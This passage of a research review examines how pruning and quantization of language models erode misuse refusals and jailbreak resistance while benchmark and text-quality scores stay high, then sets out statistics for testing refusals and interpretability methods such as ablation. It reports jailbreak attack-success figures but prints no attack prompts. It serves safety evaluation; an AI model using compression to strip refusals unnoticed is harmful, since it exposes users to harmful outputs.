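Pruning without healing lowered misuse refusals by 5 to 27 points, while quantization never lowered them by more than about 3. For Llama 3.1, ranking the seven unhealed versions by MMLU gives almost the same order as ranking them by misuse refusals, with only AWQ and SmoothQuant swapped. The two rankings are also similar for Qwen, except for one of the 2:4 versions.

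This fits poorly with the conclusion of von Rad and colleagues, who found a rank correlation of −0.04 between retained performance and safety across 17 compressed models. However, their safety score counts misuse refusals together with over-refusal and jailbreak resistance. Llama 3.1 pruned to 50% with Wanda lost nine points on misuse refusals, but its safety score was 100.67, slightly better than the dense model's, because the other two measures improved.

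The Minitron models are stronger evidence that a good MMLU score can accompany a large loss of refusals. The version with fewer layers lost only half a point on MMLU, but its refusal rate on misuse requests fell by 51 points, to less than half the original rate. Other ability tests did show damage, with losses of about 8 points on ARC-Challenge (science questions), 10 on HellaSwag (common sense) and 47 on school mathematics. The loss of refusals may come more from the healing than from the cut, since training on roughly 200 billion tokens can restore exam knowledge without restoring refusals if the text contains few of them. Whatever the cause, someone judging the finished model by MMLU alone would have missed these losses.

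In the same study, GPTQ changed Llama 3.1's MMLU score by at most 0.02 points but lowered its jailbreak resistance from 87% to 37%. For Qwen, both pruning methods at 50% lowered resistance from 87% to 35%.

These figures warrant caution. In a manual check, the automatic judge was right on only 8 of 13 jailbreak answers, compared with all 13 misuse answers. It did poorly on answers in unusual formats, such as words spelled with digits. Some values also recur suspiciously often. Three pruned versions of Llama all have a jailbreak resistance of exactly 90.97%, which is also the dense Qwen's misuse refusal rate. No whole number of successes out of the 1,300 jailbreak prompts gives 90.97%, although an average over several subsets could. The misuse results deserve more weight because the judge was more accurate on them and no values repeat within the misuse column.

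### Quantization with text quality intact

The most direct test of whether quality can stand in for safety used quantization rather than pruning. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and number format. Six were baselines and 45 were compressed versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Most used GGUF, a file format often used to run models on personal computers, at precisions from about 8 bits per weight down to about 2. The others used the 4-bit methods AWQ and GPTQ.

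Kadadekar measured quality by the coherence of a model's text and its similarity to reference answers in meaning (BERTScore) and wording (ROUGE-L). The safety tests covered refusals of AdvBench requests, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias. He classed a compressed model as a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusals fell by at least 10.

Nine of the 45 compressed versions met this definition, with refusal rates falling by 12 to 68 percentage points. BERTScore rose in five of the nine. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, it rose by 8.5 points while the refusal rate fell by 68 points. Anyone who tested safety only if quality looked suspicious would have approved that version.

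| Format | Compressed versions | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals, by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, about 4 to 8 bits | 22 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, about 3 bits | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, about 2 bits | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

In the table, none of the 22 GGUF versions at about 4 bits or more was a hidden danger, but seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions were.

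That contrast is hard to explain by rounding alone, because the 4-bit GGUF versions store weights at a similar precision. Rounding is also unlikely to improve a model's text by eight points. A difference in software or chat template between the baseline and the 4-bit version could produce both effects, and a replication would need to rule this out. Von Rad and colleagues used AWQ and GPTQ on slightly larger models and found hardly any loss of misuse refusals. Size may be part of the reason. In Kadadekar's results, the loss under GPTQ was 68 points for a model with 1 billion parameters, 21 for one with 3 billion and 12 for one with 7 billion, but the 7-billion model belongs to a different family.

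Kadadekar also found that when quality fell, safety fell in some models and rose in others. He paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways and computed the correlation for each pairing within each of the six models. Every pairing had a positive correlation in at least one model and a negative correlation in at least one other.

This result is less decisive than it sounds. If quality and safety were unrelated, each correlation would be positive or negative by chance, and all six models would have the same sign only once in 32 times, so about 35 of the 36 pairings would have split anyway. Each correlation is also calculated from only a handful of versions, so noise could hide a modest real link. No dependable relationship is visible in these data, but that does not establish that quality and safety move in opposite directions in some model families. Kadadekar treats the nine hidden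 dangers as the decisive evidence.

The study has one author, an independent researcher, and its tests were single English prompts. An AI judge supplied the main safety labels. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers, agreed on 89.9% of them and left every hidden-danger classification unchanged, but two AI judges can make the same mistakes. The quality measures differ from the usual perplexity and MMLU. The study shows that good text quality can coexist with a large loss of refusals, but it doesn't establish how often this happens after pruning.

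### Pruning and quantization side by side

The table lists the main results. Changes in ability and refusal are in percentage points unless marked otherwise, and a rise in attack success means weaker refusals.

| Study | Method | Model | Amount | Change in ability | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Wanda, attention layers only | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 20% of those layers | MMLU −0.8; perplexity ×1.03 | Refusals of jailbreaks rose |
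| Hasan and colleagues | Wanda, attention layers only | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 30% of those layers | MMLU −1.3; perplexity ×1.05 | Refusals fell below the dense model's |
| Chhabra and Khalili | Wanda, general text | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 50% | No dense score | Attack success 9% to 24% |
| Chhabra and Khalili | Wanda, safety text | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 50% | No dense score | Attack success 9% to 13% |
| Chhabra and Khalili | Wanda, general text | Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 50% | No dense score | Attack success 1% to 13% |
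| Chhabra and Khalili | Wanda, safety text | Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 50% | No dense score | Attack success 1% to 4% |
| *Fewer Weights, More Problems* | SparseGPT | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | MMLU −0.3 | Attack success 7.7% to 9.0% |
| *Fewer Weights, More Problems* | SparseGPT | Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | MMLU −5.5 | Attack success 7.7% to 17.3% |
| von Rad and colleagues | Wanda | Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | MMLU −20.8 | Misuse refusals −9.1 |
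| von Rad and colleagues | Layer pruning and healing (Minitron) | Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | MMLU −0.5 | Misuse refusals −51.0 |
| von Rad and colleagues | GPTQ (quantization) | Llama 3.1 8B | 4 bits | MMLU 0.0 | Misuse refusals +1.7; jailbreak resistance −50.0 |
| Kadadekar | GPTQ (quantization) | Llama 3.2 1B | 4 bits | BERTScore +8.5 | Refusals −68.2 |
| Kadadekar | GPTQ (quantization) | Mistral 7B | 4 bits | BERTScore −0.3 | Refusals −12.3 |

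The early view that quantization is safe and pruning isn't comes from two 2024 studies, *Decoding Compressed Trust* by Hong, Duan and colleagues, and *Beyond Perplexity* by Xu and colleagues. Chhabra and Khalili summarise both as finding almost no loss of safety in quantized models and a clear loss in pruned ones. They attribute the difference to pruning moving the internal signal behind refusals while quantization leaves it nearly in place, but they did not publish attack rates for their quantized models.

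The misuse results of von Rad and colleagues fit the early view, but Kadadekar's do not. The evidence suggests that quantization usually causes a smaller loss of refusals than removing half the weights, though some quantized models lose many. Those models often keep their ability and text quality, so the usual checks are more likely to miss the lost refusals. Pruning without healing tends to damage refusals along with ability and text quality, although Hasan and colleagues found only a small loss at 30%. The healed Minitron model with fewer layers kept its MMLU score, but its refusals and mathematics declined.

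Pruning and quantization also save different things, so "50% pruned" and "4-bit" are hard to compare. In von Rad's measurements, Llama 3.1 took up 15.0 GB when dense and 5.4 GB at 4 bits. Pruning half its weights left it at 15.0 GB because the file still stored the zeros. The 2:4 versions ran about 1.7 times as fast as the dense model, but their rate of misuse refusals fell by 19 to 27 points. Someone who mainly needs to save memory has little reason to accept the risks of unstructured pruning.

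All the refusal results in the table come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and none of those models was compressed by removing experts. The pruned models that Cerebras and NVIDIA publish are mostly larger, and several have had experts removed, so applying these figures to them is a guess. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that earlier work on safety after compression has concentrated on general language models rather than reasoning models.

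### Why the results differ

These studies disagree partly because they removed different amounts of the model. Hasan and colleagues saw refusals improve after removing about 6%, while Chhabra and Khalili saw them weaken after removing 50%. The first result doesn't show that removing 6% is generally safe, since Hasan and colleagues' model had already begun to get worse at about 10%.

Which weights are removed also matters. When Hasan and colleagues removed 20% of the weights from all layers, or only from the layers that process each token separately, Llama 2 resisted jailbreaks less well than when they pruned only the attention layers. At 50% sparsity, Chhabra and Khalili found that plain attacks succeeded 60% of the time after magnitude pruning and 17% after Wanda. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) points out that pruning methods select different weights, so the choice of method is itself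 a variable. Results for "pruning at 50%" are therefore hard to interpret without the name of the method.

Calibration text had a large effect in the one study that varied it. Safety text reduced the rise in attack success from 15 points to 4 for Llama 2 and from 12 points to 3 for Llama 3. The refusals in that text came from Llama 2, so another model's refusals protected Llama 3. The comparison was extreme, though, because the safety text contained only refusals and the other text contained none. The test requests also came from the same collection as the safety text, AdvBench, which probably makes the protection look stronger than it is. It might not extend to kinds of harm that AdvBench leaves out.

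Chhabra and Khalili ran five ability tests, on which Llama 2 averaged 61.2 when compressed with general calibration text and 59.5 with safety text. Anyone choosing the version with the higher average would have got the one with nearly twice the attack success rate. For Llama 3, the averages were 61.7 and 61.4, too close to base a choice on, but the attack success rates differed by a factor of three.

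A developer can also raise a benchmark score by calibrating on questions similar to the benchmark's. Using mathematics and science questions as calibration text, von Rad and colleagues raised a pruned Llama 3.1's score on school mathematics from 36.9% to 55.0%. The improvement in mathematics is real, but the score is now less informative about everything else, because the pruning specifically protected mathematical ability.

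The dense model's safety training limits what pruning can preserve. Of the three models that Hasan and colleagues tested, only Llama 2 Chat was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's responses to train it. It refused the most before pruning and improved the most afterwards. Mistral refused so rarely before pruning that in some categories it had almost no refusals to lose.

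Two studies of pruning aimed at safety suggest that a finding about one chat model can fail to hold for another of the same size, although neither study's method resembles ordinary compression. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) removed 50% of the weights from models using a method designed to increase safety, then tested them with the prompts of Hasan and colleagues. Llama 2 resisted 91.6% of the attacks and Vicuna 6.3%, though this was still an improvement for Vicuna. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that pruning weights involved in producing harmful text increased refusals in models with safety training and decreased them in models without it.

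Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. For one of Kadadekar's models, phrase matching and the AI judge gave refusal rates that differed by 65 points, nearly as much as the largest loss he attributes to compression. The choice of scorer also affects which models count as hidden dangers. The refusal rate of the 3-bit GGUF version on his list fell 13.6 points by the main measure, but by the judge's labels no 3-bit version changed by more than 8.2 points, below his 10-point threshold. The choice of requests matters as much. Llama 2 refused almost every AdvBench request in Hasan and colleagues' templates, whatever its sparsity, so a change appeared only on their own harder tasks.

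Two of the studies pruned the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT. Their MMLU scores were close, at 66.3 in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* and 66.7 in the study by von Rad and colleagues, but their jailbreak results differed widely. Attack success rose by about 10 points in the first study and about 52 in the second, which used different prompts and a judge that did badly on jailbreaks. A buyer could reasonably reuse either MMLU figure for this model, but would have to measure its resistance to jailbreaks again.

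## How many test prompts a claim needs

The number of harmful requests a buyer needs to send to test a pruned model's refusals depends on the claim. A few dozen can show that refusals have collapsed, but showing that the refusal rate fell by less than one percentage point can take thousands.

### When the model refuses everything

Suppose a pruned model refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test. Its measured failure rate is zero, but a model that fails to refuse 1% of such requests would also refuse all 100 in 37% of tests (0.99<sup>100</sup>), so the result can't rule out a failure rate of 1%.

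The upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate p at which a clean run of n prompts would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For 100 prompts, the limit is 2.95%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit for n prompts is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Harmful answers per million harmful requests at that rate | Clean prompts needed, 95% confidence | Clean prompts needed, 99% confidence |
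|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5% | 50,000 | 59 | 90 |
| More than 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 459 |
| More than 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| More than 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 prompts with no failures, 473 with one and 628 with two. The tester has to choose the number of prompts in advance. If a tester planned 299 prompts, saw one failure and then added 174 more, the model would get a second chance to pass, and the real confidence would be below 95%.

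These figures assume that each prompt is an independent draw. Twenty sampled responses to each of 100 prompts make 2,000 answers, but if two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, they contain only about as much information as 190 independent answers. The same problem arises when a tester puts each of 100 requests into 20 jailbreak templates.

The limit also assumes perfect scoring. If the judge catches only 90% of harmful answers, as it did in the sample that Zeng and colleagues checked, the limit for 100 prompts with no flagged answers rises from 2.95% to about 3.3%.

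### Counting the prompts on which the models differ

Many dense models comply with some harmful requests, so testers often can't expect a pruned model to refuse every one. They can instead give both models the same N prompts and compare their refusal rates. Let b be the number of prompts that only the dense model refuses, and c the number that only the pruned model refuses. The measured drop in refusal rate is (b − c)/N. Prompts that both models refuse, or that neither refuses, don't affect the difference.

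McNemar's test (1947) uses only b and c. If the two models have the same refusal rate, each changed prompt is equally likely to be a lost refusal or a gained one, like a fair coin toss. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact one-sided version for compressed models. Its p-value is the probability of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses. A small p-value means that models with the same refusal rate would rarely produce a result this lopsided.

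Suppose the dense model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and the pruned model refuses 880, with 35 refusals lost and 15 gained. If losses and gains were equally likely, the probability of at least 35 losses among the 50 changes would be 0.3%, so the result is strong evidence of a real loss. A tester who treated the two refusal rates as coming from separate sets of prompts would get a p-value of about 8% and might dismiss the same loss as noise.

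The strength of the evidence depends on the number of changes in each direction as well as the net loss. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) compares two cases in which one model beats another by ten items. In the first, the better model gets 11 items right that the other gets wrong, and the reverse happens on 1 item. In the second, the counts are 25 and 15. The one-sided p-values are 0.3% and 7.7%, so the same net difference is convincing only in the first case.

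Kübler and colleagues applied the test to six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in all. A version of Llama 3.1 8B pruned in the two-in-four pattern and then healed lost 2.59 points of accuracy, with 21% of its scores changed and a p-value far below one in a billion. The test also distinguished between two 8-bit versions of the chat model that had almost the same share of changed scores, at 8.7% and 9.0%. The first lost no accuracy, while the second lost 0.79 points, with a p-value of 0.002%.

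Kübler and colleagues reran the uncompressed 8-billion-parameter chat model, sometimes with different software or hardware, and rounding errors alone changed 1.3% to 2.8% of the scores. A second run of the unpruned model is therefore a useful baseline for pruning tests too.

To save computing time, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping items that are unlikely to change. They ran the uncompressed model ten times on 12,032 exam questions with some randomness, and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions included 86% of the changes caused by one compression method and 89% of those caused by another. For refusals, the same filter would keep the borderline requests and drop those that the uncompressed model always refuses. This would be an efficient way to look for damage, but it would miss cases where compression removed a firm refusal, and the resulting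 rate would no longer describe the full set of requests.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

McNemar's test measures the evidence against the assumption that the models are equal. With few prompts, that evidence may be weak even when the loss is large. Suppose a pruned model loses four refusals on 100 prompts and gains none. If the models were equal, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the chance that all four were losses would be 6.25%. The measured loss is four percentage points, but it is not significant at the usual 5% level.

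The chance of detecting a real loss depends on the number of prompts and on the share whose results change after compression. By Kübler and colleagues' approximation, a test of 200 prompts, 5% of which change, would detect a true loss of two percentage points only about 35% of the time. If a non-significant result counted as a pass, testing on fewer prompts would make a damaged model more likely to pass.

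### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test reverses the starting assumption. It presumes that the pruned model has lost at least δ, the largest acceptable loss, and approves the model only if the data are strong enough to reject that. In practice, the tester computes an upper limit on the loss at 95% confidence and checks whether it is below δ:

upper limit = (b − c)/N + 1.645 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

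A standard normal variable has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.645. For the bank that tolerates a loss of two percentage points, suppose 39 of 773 prompts change.

| Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Measured loss | Upper limit | Non-inferiority, 2-point margin | McNemar's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 0.1 points | 1.5 points | Pass | 50% |
| 25 | 14 | 1.4 points | 2.7 points | Fail | 5.4% |

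The difference is not significant in either row under McNemar's test. But in the second row the true loss could well be more than two points, so the bank would have to reject the model or test it on more prompts.

The same reasoning gives the number of prompts. If the models are equally good and a share ψ of prompts changes, the measured loss varies around zero with a standard deviation of √(ψ/N). The upper limit adds 1.645 of these standard deviations. To pass 80% of the time, the test also has to allow for bad luck of 0.84 standard deviations. The margin must cover both:

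δ = (1.645 + 0.842) · √(ψ/N), so N ≈ 6.18 · ψ/δ²

With 5% of prompts changed and a margin of two points, N is 6.18 × 0.05/0.0004, or 773.

| Share of prompts that change | 2-point margin | 1-point margin | 0.5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 310 | 1,237 | 4,947 |
| 5% | 773 | 3,092 | 12,366 |
| 10% | 1,546 | 6,183 | 24,731 |
| 20% | 3,092 | 12,366 | 49,461 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. Dhoka and colleagues, and Chhabra and Khalili, each tested refusals on 100 harmful requests, which was enough to reveal the large losses they found. But if the outcome had changed on 5% of prompts, a test of that size could have ruled out only losses larger than about 5.6 points.

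Before the test, the tester needs to estimate ψ, the share of prompts that one model refuses and the other doesn't, from either a small trial run or the refusal rates. If both models refuse 98% of the prompts, they can differ on at most 4%, so 619 prompts would be enough for a two-point margin.

The sample sizes in the table also assume that pruning causes no true loss. If pruning lowers the refusal rate by one percentage point, only one point of the two-point margin is left to allow for sampling error, and the test needs about four times as many prompts. A developer who expects a small loss should plan for the larger sample, because without it a model with an acceptable loss will probably fail the test.

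The formula becomes unreliable when very few prompts change. If none do, it gives an upper limit of zero even after only 20 prompts, which are too few to rule out a small loss. The tester can use the zero-failure limit instead, since the net loss can't exceed the share of refusals lost. With no lost refusals, 149 prompts are enough to rule out a loss of more than two points.

### Picking the best of many pruned versions

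Developers usually try several sparsities, pruning methods and calibration texts, and keep the version with the best results. Suppose 20 versions each fail to refuse 3% of harmful requests, and the developer tests each one on its own set of 100 prompts. Any one version has a 4.8% chance of refusing all 100, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 62%. The developer would then release that version and claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3%, although it is no better than the rest. Testing all versions on the same prompts reduces the problem, because their results tend to rise and fall together, but does not eliminate it.

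The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of versions. With 20 versions, each is allowed a 0.25% chance of error. Because 0.0025 is 0.05 squared, a version needs 200 clean prompts to support a claim that would otherwise need 100. With 400 versions, it would need 300. The number of prompts per version therefore grows slowly, but the developer has to run every version on the longer test.

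Another remedy is to choose the version on one set of prompts and test it on a fresh set. The second test needs no correction as long as the developer tests only the chosen version. If that version fails and the developer tries the runner-up on the same prompts, the second test needs a correction too.

Fixed-sequence testing allows a developer to test several versions if it sets their order beforehand. Each version is tested at the full 5% significance level until one fails, and all the versions before that one are approved. The procedure can approve a bad version only if the first bad version in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The order matters a great deal because a weak version that fails early ends the testing before the good versions after it are tried.

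### Guarantees for pruned and accelerated models

*Learn then Test* (2021) turns these ideas into a general method for choosing the settings of a trained model. The user picks a risk, such as the failure rate on harmful requests, and sets a limit for it. For each candidate setting, the method tests the assumption that the risk exceeds the limit, correcting for the number of settings. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, none of the approved settings breaks the limit. This guarantee holds for a finite number of test items. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that it also holds for any data distribution and however good or bad the original model is. The test items must, however, be independent draws from the distribution the model will be used on.

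In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) applied this method to BERT-base, an older language model with 12 layers, on five text classification tasks. They pruned and accelerated the model by removing attention heads, dropping unimportant words from the input, and stopping after an early layer if the model was already confident. Different combinations of thresholds for these three techniques gave 6,480 versions of the model.

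A Bonferroni correction for that many versions would be very strict, so Pareto Testing splits the data in two. It uses the first part to find the versions with the best trade-offs between accuracy and computation, and to order them by how likely they are to meet the accuracy limit. It then runs fixed-sequence testing on the second part and picks the approved version that needs the least computation.

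Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues repeated the experiment on many random splits of the data, allowing a 10% chance of breaking the limit. When they chose the version that needed the least computation among those that seemed to meet the limit, without correcting for the number of versions, it broke the limit more than 10% of the time. The versions chosen by Pareto Testing broke it no more than 10% of the time and needed less computation than those chosen by the other corrected methods.

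Two details of their work would suit a test of refusals. First, they measured the loss of accuracy by counting items that the full model got right and the pruned one got wrong, without giving credit for changes in the other direction. For refusals, this would limit b/N, the share of refusals lost, so gains on some requests couldn't hide losses on others. This standard is stricter than one based on net loss. In the first row of the bank's table, 20 refusals lost out of 773 give an upper limit of about 3.7%, so a model that passed on net loss would fail a two-point limit on lost refusals.

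They set a limit for the worst class as well as for the average. A tester could likewise set one for each type of harm or each language. If the model is released only when every group passes, each group can be tested at the full 5% significance level without correcting for multiple tests. A model that is unsafe in one group would be released only if it passed that group's test, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, each group needs its own 773 prompts, so five groups need 3,865. A good model is also more likely to fail by chance when it has to pass more tests.

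The experiments provide little evidence about chat models, because they tested BERT-base on classifying texts, which involves no refusals. But the statistical guarantee doesn't depend on the type of model, so the method should also work for refusals if the scoring is accurate. It is unclear how many useful versions it would approve.

### Failures too rare to sample

Testing for failures rarer than one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of prompts, and having people check the scores becomes expensive. Several methods are designed to estimate such rates from fewer runs, but they need stronger assumptions.

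A model's refusal is rarely certain. It may refuse a request in every test and still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities show how close each query came to a failure, even when the test run recorded none.

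The method then extrapolates from the riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. If the riskiest 1% of queries have a probability above 10<sup>−6</sup> and the riskiest 0.1% have one above 10<sup>−4</sup>, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases take it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have a probability of roughly 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

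They checked these forecasts on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer to any one query among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these experiments, they computed the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single run of the model. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. In a smaller experiment that sampled real answers, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

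Errors of that size make the method too imprecise to certify that refusals survive pruning, but it could still warn that they may not. If the original and pruned models both refuse every test prompt, but the highest elicitation probabilities are a thousand times larger in the pruned model, the pruned model is more likely to produce failures in a large deployment. Jones and colleagues did not test pruned models, so a tester would first have to check that the straight-line pattern still holds after pruning.

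In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied even rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the model's first choice. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, and found the true probabilities by running it about 4.3 billion times.

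One approach, importance sampling, deliberately draws inputs that are likely to cause the event, then weights each one to correct for this. If an input is 100,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original one, its weight is 1/100,000. The other approach uses the model's internal signals. It splits the signal from each input into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works well only if the two parts are independent, which uncorrelated parts may not be.

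Importance sampling did better in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that on the same benchmark it often failed to find any input that caused the rarest events, and so returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, which removed the zeros. A real tester doesn't know the true probabilities, so they would be left with an estimate of zero and could wrongly conclude that the event never happens.

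Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If each of eight successive thresholds lets through a tenth of the samples that reach it, the estimated probability is 0.1<sup>8</sup>, or one in 100 million. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the recombination method on two of three models and roughly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate, which is usually the better error for a safety test.

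All of this work used models with one to four layers, inputs of independently drawn tokens, and single-token events. A harmful answer is many tokens long and responds to a meaningful request. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not safety certificates. They also describe a method by Angell and colleagues (2026) that is closer to a refusal test. The method alters a model's internal signals to make the model give harmful answers more often, then reweights those answers to estimate how often the unaltered model would give them to the same request.

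### Requests unlike the test prompts

Every limit and guarantee above applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test prompts. If a tester draws 2,995 requests at random from the harmful requests that a service received last month, and the model refuses them all, the 0.1% limit applies to harmful requests like last month's. Results from public lists of harmful requests are harder to interpret, because nobody drew those lists at random from a larger set of requests. Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark items may be hand-picked, but treat them as random draws to make the statistics possible.

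People who want a harmful answer don't draw their prompts at random either. Even if they did, someone using a script would have a 95% chance of getting a harmful answer within 30,000 attempts at a failure rate of 0.01%. They can succeed in far fewer attempts by keeping the wording that almost worked and changing the rest. Jones and colleagues note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model in this way, and acknowledge that they did not study what happens to their own forecasts when the queries change.

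A tester can extend the guarantee to some attacks by including them in the test. For example, the tester could draw harmful requests at random, run the same automated attack on the original and compressed models with a fixed number of attempts per request, and count the requests for which it succeeds on each model. The sample-size formulas then apply to that attack with that number of attempts, but not to new attacks or to the same attack with ten times as many attempts.

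## Ablation, internal probes and quick screens

Direct tests are narrow in scope and demanding to run, so researchers have also tried indirect methods. They have switched off parts of a network to see which behaviour changes, compared the internal signals behind refusals before and after compression, and computed quick warning scores. These methods can help researchers locate damage or choose which models to test first, but in the experiments so far, none has been reliable enough to replace a direct test.

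### Switching off one part at a time

When an experimenter ablates a part of a network, the later layers still need some input in its place. If a(x) is the part's output on input x, the usual replacements are:

- **Zero ablation:** 0
- **Mean ablation:** the average of a(x) over many inputs
- **Resample ablation:** a(x′), the part's output on another input x′ drawn at random

Suppose a company uses a model to turn customers' emails into records in JSON, a strict data format that proved fragile under compression in Wang and Bagci's experiments. JSON is a convenient example because it is harmless, rare in ordinary text, and easy for a program to check. The dense model's output is valid 96% of the time, but only 70% of the time when layer 20 is zeroed. The drop may mean that layer 20 is important for keeping the format, or it may mean only that the later layers fail on unfamiliar input, since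 they have never received a signal without layer 20's contribution.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the misleading effect of the replacement "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median part of the network, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. Most of the damage in the usual measurements therefore came from the replacement rather than the missing information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) likewise reports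 that a reduced model must keep more parts to perform well if the removed ones are set to zero instead of their mean output.

Zero ablation is still useful to someone who prunes a model, because deleting a layer or an attention head has the same effect. If the later layers fail on the unusual input, users will see that failure. Ablating with the best constant is probably a better guide to what healing could repair, since healing lets the remaining layers adapt to the gap. Expert pruning differs from both because the router sends the deleted expert's tokens to other experts.

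A more targeted method copies signals between two runs of the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend choosing two prompts that differ only in the property of interest. The company could run the same email twice, first with an instruction to answer in JSON and then with one to answer in plain sentences. If copying layer 20's signal from the second run into the first makes the model write sentences, that layer carries information about the format. The email is the same in both runs, so the effect can't come from losing its content. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that score answers, suggests zero ablation only when no such pair is available.

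### Parts that back each other up

Ablating a single part can also make it look less important than it is, because other parts may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named player plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the model's top answer.

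In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, and components that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a component as unimportant just because ablating it has little effect.

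Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same compensation for single attention heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. They define it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of it to a rescaling step at the end of the network. Removing one contribution usually shrinks the total signal, and the rescaling then enlarges what is left, so self-repair doesn't always mean that the network has a backup component. But in the name-completion task, where researchers first observed self-repair, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes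 39% of it to two attention heads.

Pruning removes many parts at once, so it can remove a part together with its backup. Suppose the closing bracket of a JSON record has a logit 1.0 higher than that of the next most likely token. Part A contributes 1.0 to this lead. Part B, in a later layer, contributes 0.1, but it contributes 0.7 more when A is missing.

| Parts removed | Lead of the closing bracket |
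|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| A | 0.7 |
| B | 0.9 |
| A and B, predicted by adding the separate losses | 0.6 |
| A and B, actual | −0.1 |

The model still closes the record after either removal alone, but not after both. Any pruning method that scores parts separately and deletes the lowest-scoring ones can therefore delete both. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers and about 4.3 billion subsets, so testing every combination is impractical.

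### Putting the pruned weights back

A restoration test avoids much of this problem by starting from the pruned model, in which the parts and their backups are already damaged. The tester copies the dense model's weights back into one layer at a time and measures the behaviour after each change. If V is the share of valid JSON records, the share of the loss that a layer recovers is

(V<sub>restored</sub> − V<sub>pruned</sub>)/(V<sub>dense</sub> − V<sub>pruned</sub>)

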